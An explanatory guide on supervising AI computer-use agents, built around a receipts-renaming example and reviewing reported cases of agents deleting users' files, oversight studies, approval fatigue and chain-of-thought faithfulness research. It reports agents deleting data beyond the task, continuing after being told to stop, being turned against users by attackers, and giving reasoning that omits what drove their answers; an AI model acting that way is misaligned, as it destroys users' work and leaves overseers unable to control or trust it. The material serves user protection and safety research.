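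| Files | Claude can change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt doesn't apply | Claude's training teaches it to avoid risky operations such as changing or deleting files, but it may occasionally do so |
| Isolation | No sandbox | No sandbox |

The two descriptions can both be true. Claude asks for permission once per application and doesn't ask again for individual clicks inside it. The scan that Anthropic calls action review looks for hostile instructions, and there's no indication that it would catch a mistake by Claude, such as selecting the wrong folder in a file manager and deleting it. Training makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. The first page is the better guide for deciding what to allow because it makes clear that the deletion prompt doesn't apply.

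For the receipts, the user can switch off computer use, since the job only involves reading files and running scripts. "Automatically approve" is then a reasonable setting if the folder contains copies. If it holds the only scans, "Manually approve" is worth the interruptions, though backing up the scans is more important.

### Three reported deletions

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, November 6, 2026). In a message that NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes from Baude's screenshot, Claude admitted the deletion and said it had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes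 yet.

Baude recovered everything through Dropbox's version history, which kept old versions that the deletion hadn't touched. The Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo adds that the cause is unknown and that Baude didn't say which version of Claude he used, so we can't tell from this case whether Cowork's deletion prompt failed. The case does show that a task with no reason to delete anything can still end in deletion.

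In the second case, a developer called Craig used Claude Code to repair software for analyzing stock options. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to replace an old test copy, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but points to another folder. These junctions pointed to the live files.

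The agent wrote its own clean-up script in Python. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but didn't recognize junctions. The script followed the junctions into the live folder and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 48,218 were live files and 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It was deleting about 540 files a second, so nobody could have stopped it in time to save much.

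Craig lost his version history along with the files. He used Git, a program that records earlier versions of a project and by default stores them in a folder inside it. The script deleted the stored contents but left the index, so Git could still list 7,221 file paths but couldn't restore the files. He had no copy on another machine, and neither account mentions a recovery. Working on a copy protects the originals only if nothing in the copied folder links back to them. A folder of receipt scans is unlikely to contain junctions, but a work folder that somebody else set up might.

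The largest of the three losses by volume was the 700 GB that developer Sebastien Guillemot lost in August 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Tired of agents leaving temporary files behind, he asked Claude Fable for a script that would confine each agent to its own temporary folder and clean up afterwards. He rejected the first version as too complicated. Because the script looked risky, Anthropic's software automatically switched him to another model, Opus 4.8, which tested the safeguards on his real machine. The test's clean-up step reused a variable name, so the deletion command ran on his home directory.

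Guillemot's post of August 26, which Campbell (2026) reproduced on Mastodon, blamed Fable and said everything was gone. In fact, Opus 4.8 ran the test, and Guillemot later reconstructed most of the data from Git, the package manager Nix and the logs of his agent sessions. But he had no daily backup, and recovery of this kind depends on luck. The automatic switch may have contributed, though nobody has shown that Fable would have avoided the error. The technical lesson is to test anything that deletes or renames files in a place where a failure does no harm. For the receipts, that means trying the script on copies of five scans first.

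All three cases rest on the user's own account. Baude is a named professor and posted a screenshot of the agent's admission, and Guillemot posted an image of the terminal output. The junction case has the weakest support, because it comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* has "allegedly" in its headline. The mechanism is plausible, though, and anyone can check that junctions and symbolic links are different in Windows.

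### Backups that the agent can't reach

In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, some or all of the harm was permanent. In another 29%, recovery took substantial effort, and in the remaining 31% it was easy. Public reports probably overrepresent severe cases, but the range of outcomes shows how much recovery depends on the kind of backup.

| Kind of copy | If the agent deletes or overwrites the receipts | If it deletes everything it can write to on the computer | If the disk fails |
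|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized folder without old versions | Lost, because the change spreads to the other copies | Lost | Survives online |
| Version history inside the folder, such as Git | Recoverable up to the last saved version | Lost | Lost |
| Version history kept by an online service | Recoverable while the service keeps old versions | Recoverable, unless the agent can also delete them online | Recoverable |
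| Snapshot on the same disk | Recoverable if the snapshot covers the folder | Usually recoverable, unless the agent has administrator rights | Lost |
| Copy on a drive that is unplugged | Recoverable as of the day of the copy | Recoverable | Recoverable |

Synchronization makes every copy the same, so it spreads deletions as well as new files. It is therefore not a backup, though people often take it for one. Baude got his notes back because Dropbox also keeps old versions. How long a service keeps them depends on the service and often on the plan. The user should look this up before the job, because a wrong amount or file name may go unnoticed until the tax return is due.

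A snapshot is a record of a disk or folder at one moment, which the operating system or file system keeps apart from the ordinary files. It is quick to make and useful for undoing an afternoon's work. Zhong and colleagues point out that folder snapshots cover only the folders somebody chose in advance, and that restoring a whole disk may also discard unrelated changes. If the user answered letters while the agent renamed receipts, restoring the disk to undo the renaming could also delete the letters.

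An offline copy survives almost anything the agent does, but it is only as recent as the last time somebody plugged in the drive. A separate machine that makes copies on a schedule is a good compromise. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* describes a mortgage seller named Zac who let Claude Code work overnight with all permission prompts switched off. On the night of October 6, 2026, a badly assembled command emptied his C drive. He recovered 98% of his files from a network storage device that copied his computer every evening. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the product's automatic mode would almost certainly have blocked the command, which may be right but is a developer's judgment about its own product.

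A backup on a network drive gives little protection if the agent can write to that drive, because the agent can change or delete the backup as well as the originals. If each nightly backup overwrites the last, damaged files will replace the good copies the next evening, so it's better to keep several dated copies.

For 250 receipts, these preparations take a few minutes. The user copies the folder to a USB drive, opens two or three scans from the drive to check that they work, and unplugs it. An online service with version history is nearly as good, provided the agent has no connector to it. Listing the original files at the same time will help with the check at the end. If something goes wrong, the user should stop the agent and restore the files personally, even if the agent offers to do it.

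### How to word the request

A short, loose request is quick to write and leaves the agent free to find a method the user wouldn't have thought of, but some everyday words can lead it to delete files. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which looked for harmless-sounding requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage, attributes 100 of its cases (22.9%) to requests for a "clean", "tidy" or "minimal" result. Agents treated source files and backups as clutter, especially when the request mentioned a shortage of space or asked for only the final file to remain. "Tidy up my receipts and leave only the spreadsheet" would therefore be a poor way to begin this job. The 22.9% isn't the chance that a request to tidy a folder will end badly, because the researchers were searching for wordings that cause harm.

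Agents sometimes delete files even when their instructions are precise. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents deleting files that users had asked them to archive or rename. In 38 of the 290 reports, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context window during a long session. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, blamed a lost instruction when an agent called OpenClaw deleted her emails. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, she had told it to wait for her approval, but it lost that instruction when it summarized the conversation. Telling an agent not to delete anything is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a backup.

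A good request for the receipts might read: "Rename the scans in this folder by date and vendor. If a name is already taken, add a number. If two scans show the same purchase, move one to a folder called Duplicates. Don't delete or overwrite anything. Save a list of old and new names, and ask me about any pair you're unsure of." The rule about names that are already taken would prevent the overwritten scans, provided the agent's script follows it.

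## What the user sees during the work and what watching catches

After the user sends the request about the receipts, the agent may work for ten or twenty minutes. Meanwhile, the product shows a running account of the job, and the user can follow it, answer questions or stop the run. The software that carries out the tool calls produces part of this account, and the model writes the rest.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried tasks in nine agent systems and found three common layouts. Some systems list the steps, and each step opens the matching screenshot. Others show the agent's activity or reasoning inside the screenshots and add a slider for moving through the run. A few only replay the screenshots, with no list of actions. Anthropic says Cowork shows progress indicators and some form of Claude's reasoning.

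### Which lines come from real events

| On the screen | Where it comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or to-do list | The model writes the items, and often decides when to tick them off | A tick may only mean that the model considers the step finished |
| Line for a tool call | The software adds it when the call runs, but a model may supply the wording | "Organizing receipts" could stand for a rename, a move or a deletion |
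| List of files | The software compiles it from the tool calls | It may omit files that a script changed, if the software only recorded that the script ran |
| Screenshot | The software captures the screen | It shows one moment, and only the part of a page that was visible |
| Displayed reasoning | The model, often with a further step that condenses the text | It can leave out doubts or give a wrong reason |
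| Approval request | The software pauses the run and shows the action; a model may write the description | It may show a command without its effect |

Products don't usually mark which lines come from the action log and which a model wrote, but clicking on a line often helps. If it opens to an exact command, a file path and some output, it almost certainly comes from the log. If nothing opens, it may be a label that a model wrote.

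*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works mainly in a browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. According to the text on the screen, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

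### Where the displayed reasoning comes from

Raw reasoning helps OpenAI's models plan and use tools, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, but customers who use these models through OpenAI's servers can't read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the raw text won't be available from the hosted models "for the time being". Developers can read it only if they use gpt-oss, a family of models OpenAI released for anyone to run.

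Customers can get a summary of the model's reasoning, but not the raw text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, gives "safety" as the reason. OpenAI probably also wants to keep competitors from using the raw text to train their own models.

How much a reasoning summary leaves out depends on the model's summarizer, the component that writes it. OpenAI's developer guide, as quoted in a forum reply to JD42 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, says the company's computer-use model supports a "concise" summarizer, while o4-mini supports a "detailed" one. JD42 had complained that even the concise summary came back empty.

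A product might also show no reasoning at all. OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models, returns a summary only if the developer asks for one, as a reply in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* points out. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, an apparent OpenAI employee confirmed that o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the request included tools. Agents always use tools, so this affected the cases where a user would most want to follow along. By then, OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5. An empty reasoning panel doesn't show that the model acted without reasoning.

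Anthropic says that in Cowork, Claude "surfaces its reasoning and approach", but doesn't specify in its introduction to the product whether users see the raw reasoning or a summary.

An invented example shows what a summary can lose. Suppose the model's raw reasoning about one receipt is:

> The date is 03/04/2026. Most receipts in this folder put the month first, but this café is in Lisbon, so it could be 3 April. I can't tell from the scan. I'll use March 4 for now so that the script runs, and maybe flag it later.

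The user sees this invented summary:

> Reading the remaining dates and converting them to a single format.

The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the agent's doubt and its idea of flagging the receipt. A user who had read the raw text would have looked at that scan. But raw reasoning about 250 receipts could run to tens of thousands of words, and hardly anyone would read all of it. It is better to ask the agent to add a spreadsheet column marking every uncertain value, because the column remains after the reasoning has scrolled away.

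*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that programmers interviewed for the study also didn't always find displayed reasoning easy to use. Whether the raw reasoning reflects what drove the model's choice is a separate question.

### What people notice

The most realistic evidence comes from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. The researchers planted no errors, but the agent made many. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

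The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people caught this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment. That is a poor basis for oversight, especially since most participants said they wanted to do something else while the agent worked.

The other two studies tested how well people can review a record of finished work, rather than watch it live. In the second, twelve people used three experimental displays to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how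 hard the tasks were. But the participants' explanations support the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

The third study compared an improved version of the requirements display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the averages in the paper imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new one (230 seconds instead of 271), but their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These numbers are rough because there were so few participants, but a tidier display evidently can make users more confident without helping them find more errors.

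Confidence was just as unhelpful in a larger experiment with programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In about 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

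People who found the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8). They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably because they were reading. Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, while advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but probably not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These groups are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

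Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. The receipts spreadsheet has no automatic checks, but a row count of 240 could have the same effect. Someone who sees the expected number of rows may stop looking, although the count doesn't show whether the amounts are right. Receipts are easier to check than code, because anyone can compare an amount with a scan without knowing how to program.

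People do even worse when the agent is working against them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) put 303 participants through scenarios in which an attacker had turned the agent against its user, and only 8.6% noticed. Domain experts were more vulnerable in some of the scenarios. Hidden text in a receipt could in principle turn an agent against its user, who can't count on noticing this from the agent's messages.

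There is some evidence that supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people who supervised an agent on web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, the supervisors were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working without an agent, largely because they were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they watched the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and its live actions on a split screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

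All these experiments probably overstate what people catch at home. Participants knew they were being observed, and they had nothing else to do except in the study that made them run several tasks at once. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so they depend on the final report.

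People's own impressions can't show how much they miss. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports that people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only considered it plausible, but people can't report failures they never noticed.

### Checking at set points instead of watching

Stopping the agent at a few chosen points may work better than watching it continuously. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people and a simulated agent that did online shopping, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did seven trials, six of them with a planted error. In three of those six, the agent paused for confirmation during the run, and in the other three the user could check only at the end.

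The researchers used a model to choose the pauses that minimize the user's expected time. Each pause takes a few seconds. Without pauses, an early error spoils everything after it, and the user must find the wrong step and then wait for the agent to redo the rest. The risk of an error grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

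Pauses reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The main results concern time and preference, so they don't show that pauses help people notice errors they would otherwise have missed. Participants may also have been unusually alert, since almost every trial contained an error.

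For the receipts, this supports one early check. The user could ask the agent to read ten receipts, show the rows, and wait. If the agent has swapped the day and the month, it has to redo ten receipts rather than 250.

### Why approval requests lose their value

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published dataset on how people supervise agents, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

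Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but no one can tell from the data how many harmful actions users let through. Users who have switched off approvals also can't correct the agent without interrupting it. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and it is much easier to stay attentive for that long than through a twenty-minute job on receipts.

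Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests. Refusals are therefore rare, but this doesn't prove that users approve without reading. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have approved 93% of them. The rarity of refusals is still the root of the problem, because each harmless request makes the next one look less worth reading, so the user is least attentive by the time a bad one arrives. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can involve hundreds of prompts. They judged that the review process contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents they collected, and in 31 of these the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

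*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 80 volunteers that more information does help. Each person saw one of four kinds of approval request and made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and the file name looked fine, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoice data.

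| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

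Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence statement may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the statement could also have had no effect. In the receipts job, such a statement might read: "This script will rename 250 files. Ten will replace existing files." The statement is trustworthy only if it comes from software that tracks the files. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, and it detected 89.2% of the violations in their tests.

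Better prompts also take longer to read. At 16.3 seconds each, 200 short prompts would take 54 minutes. At 33.2 seconds each, 200 better ones would take almost two hours, which is longer than many jobs justify. So if the prompts are improved, there also have to be far fewer of them.

### Proposals for asking less often

In Cowork's automatic mode, which Anthropic is making the default on most plans, a model reviews the agent's actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, thinks this is better than asking people to approve everything, because they get tired of approving. But he points out that, on the figures he was discussing, the automatic mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

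Another approach is to let users write standing rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared both approaches with approving every action. The 113 participants didn't work in software, which makes them more like the users of office agents than most participants in this area of research. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

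People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In the second group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so getting fewer requests didn't make people stricter. Participants who had written their own rules blocked only about 40%. Four out of five of their rules were "ask", which left the decision to them later. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group.

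Fatigue can't explain much of this, since 18 decisions take about two minutes. It seems more likely that the actions looked helpful. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many users might want that. Fewer would probably want the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which had nothing to do with the task. Yet 35% of those who decided on every action approved the deletion, as did 59% of those asked in the rules group.

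*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes that agents show a plan before they start and ask for confirmation before irreversible steps. It also suggests that they prefer actions the user can undo, such as moving a file to the recycle bin. The proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

Asking only before irreversible steps would reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take for outside developers are irreversible, which would leave one or two prompts out of 200. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, almost half of which were in software engineering. The main difficulty is recognizing irreversible steps. A renaming script, for example, can overwrite files without containing a delete command. Yan's timesheet also shows that some people will approve an unnecessary deletion even when the request is clear.

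Approving a plan once can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the job, for instance if the plan includes "delete duplicates", but it can't reveal errors that arise later. A plan to look up the aquarium's prices and calculate the savings would have looked fine, because the agent invented the child's price only after failing to find it. Magentic-UI also lets users edit the plan, and participants liked being able to add their preferences. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues, in which involving people in the planning didn't help them trust the agent to the right degree. Editing the plan is therefore a poor way to check the agent's work, though it helps users tell the agent what they want.

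### What to watch in the receipts job

A script can rename 250 files in a second, which is too fast for anyone to stop it. The useful time to watch is before it runs, while the agent reads the first receipts and when it asks for permission to continue. After that, the user can safely do something else and return for the result. Three signs are worth looking for because each is easy to recognize without understanding the agent's code.

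The agent has no reason to leave the receipts folder, so watching which files it reads is a good habit here. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 26.2% of practitioners reported doing this. The user should pause the run if a path to another folder appears, or if the agent asks to connect another folder or to control an application such as the file manager or an email program. There may be a harmless explanation. For example, the agent may be looking for the list of expense categories because the user didn't copy it into the folder.

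The job also requires no deletions, so the user can refuse every request to delete something without judging it. This includes requests to "clean up", "replace" or "remove temporary files". A few leftover files do no harm, and the user can delete them after checking the result. In Yan's experiment, few people chose "never" as a rule, but when they did, the software blocked every excessive action the rule covered.

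The number of scans should remain 250 throughout. It's best to keep the folder open in the computer's own file manager, where the count doesn't depend on anything the model writes. Once the agent has finished, there should be 240 scans in the main folder and ten in Duplicates, plus the spreadsheet and the list of names. If the total has dropped to 240, the script has probably overwritten ten files. If the agent's messages mention 247 receipts, the user should ask about the other three. The count reveals only missing files, not genuine purchases that the agent set aside as duplicates.

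If one of these signs appears, the user should press the stop button rather than type an objection. Yan recounts that the safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails told it to stop, but it carried on. The model has to interpret a typed message, whereas a stop button normally acts on the software that runs the tool calls. Stopping doesn't undo anything, so the user should compare the folder with the backup before letting the agent continue.

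## Whether the displayed reasoning reflects what drove the action

The user can count the scans to check whether any are missing, whatever the agent writes about them. Displayed reasoning is harder to use as evidence because it is also presented as an explanation of why the agent acted. When the agent filed the dinner under "client entertainment", the user could see both the large bill and the manager's note asking for that category, but not which of them led the agent to choose it.

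Faithfulness, the match between the stated reasoning and what drove the action, is easy to confuse with correctness. If the agent chose "client entertainment" for the dinner because of the note, its stated reasoning is unfaithful even if the category is correct. Conversely, if the agent writes "the amount is too faint to read, so I'll assume 40 euros" and enters 40, its reasoning is faithful, but the amount on the receipt may be 48.

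A model can write a clear explanation for almost any choice, including one it made for some other reason, so the readability of its displayed reasoning does not show that the reasoning drove the action.

### How the hint test works

Reading the reasoning more closely won't reveal whether it is faithful. Researchers therefore change something that could influence the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The most common version is the hint test:

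1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. The hint might be a sentence saying that a professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option, since the hint presumably caused the change.
4. They count how many of these cases have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

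The result is a ratio:

Faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

Suppose researchers ask a model to put each of 100 receipts into one of four categories. They then ask again, adding a note that the accountant would choose "travel". The model changes its answer to "travel" for 30 receipts and acknowledges the note in its reasoning for 18 of those. The faithfulness rate is 18/30, or 60%. The other 70 receipts don't count, even if the model mentioned the note and rejected it.

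Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In that paper, Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as an answer from a supposed expert, and found that the cues influenced models whose reasoning never mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, to see whether the answer changed. If it doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying much on that text. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

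Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large hint test on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of openness. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

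### Results from twelve models

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers let other people run them. He used 498 questions, 300 from the broad exam collection MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With six kinds of hint, this came to 41,832 runs. The five hints that consisted of text changed the answer to the hinted option 10,276 times. (The sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list.)

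Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models judged the cases where it found none.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
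| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
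| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often then presented their answer as the result of their own analysis. The same could happen with the expense claim. If the agent mentions the manager's note in its reasoning and then writes mostly about the size of the bill, the user knows that the agent took the note into account, but not that the note decided the category.

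The rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge counted more things as an acknowledgment. A single faithfulness rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the hints and the method for counting acknowledgments.

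Comparisons within Young's study are more informative. As judged by Claude, the faithfulness rate, or the share of influential hints that a model acknowledged, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. More accurate models tended to have higher rates. The six that answered the most questions correctly without hints averaged about 78%, and the other six about 60%. But models with similar accuracy could differ widely. Without hints, Seed-1.6-Flash answered 71.8% of the questions correctly and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think 73.3%, yet OLMo acknowledged 81.0% of the hints that influenced it, about twice Seed's rate. Model size was a poor predictor of faithfulness. An agent's good results are some evidence that its explanations are faithful, but not enough to rely on.

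The test has weaknesses. Some answers would have changed even without the hint, because a model doesn't always answer the same way twice. With four options, an answer that changes at random has a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted option. The hint didn't cause that change, but reasoning that leaves it out still counts as unfaithful. The test also covers only the hint that the researchers planted, so a model can acknowledge it and still leave out something else that affected the answer.

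All of these were exam questions. The hint about an earlier answer, which models acknowledged least, is probably the closest to office work. An agent that processes 250 receipts keeps encountering its own earlier decisions, and it may also find last year's spreadsheet. If it puts a taxi ride under "client entertainment" because it did so with the previous one, it may well give a different reason in its displayed reasoning.

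Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an agent might often leave out the sources that helped it. An example is the agent in the receipts job that copied amounts from a bank statement and reached the correct total.

### What reaches the final answer

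Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and final answers from the same runs separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. In one extreme case, the open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 final answers.

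The models were not necessarily hiding anything. Their reasoning often runs to thousands of words, while a short answer to an exam question has little room to explain what influenced it. A word search is also imprecise. Young's list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in long reasoning unrelated to the hint.

Still, someone who reads only the answer will miss much of what the reasoning contains. Most users of office agents are closer to that position than to Young's, since they see the final message and perhaps a summary of the raw reasoning. If the manager's note influenced forty categories, the user is more likely to find out by asking for a spreadsheet column with the source of each category than from the final message. The agent could fill in that column incorrectly too, but it would have to give a source for each row.

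### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Reasoning can also mislead by making a decision look harder than it was. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer from its unfinished reasoning. First, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the numbers inside the model as it runs. Second, they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once. Third, they had another model read the text so far and judge whether the reasoning had committed to an answer.

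If the first two methods find the answer long before the reader can, the text lags behind the model's actual state. This happened on many of the easier MMLU questions. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change.

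The reasoning evidently followed the formation of the answer more closely on the harder GPQA questions than on MMLU, at least in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on. A gap of zero between the two rates would mean that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

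Expressions of doubt also carried some information. On a question about the programming language Python, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first favored the answer for version 2, then wrote that the question was about version 3. The probe's prediction switched at about the same point. Across 522 of the model's MMLU answers, second thoughts and sudden realizations made up about 2.0% of the steps in answers where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the rest. According to the paper's abstract, these moments appear "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts in belief, but that seems too strong for a difference of roughly two to one. The researchers also found no consistent link between when a second thought was written and when the probe's prediction shifted.

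In the receipts job, a line such as "wait, this café is in Lisbon, so the day may come first" gives the user good reason to check the date on that receipt. But a long, careful discussion of whether a taxi ride counts as travel is weak evidence that the agent was in doubt.

### Which steps make a difference

Even when reasoning affects the answer, the reader may not be able to tell which part affected it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps. After each step, they had the model finish its solution 50 times and recorded how often it reached the original run's final answer. They counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it had changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than ten percentage points.

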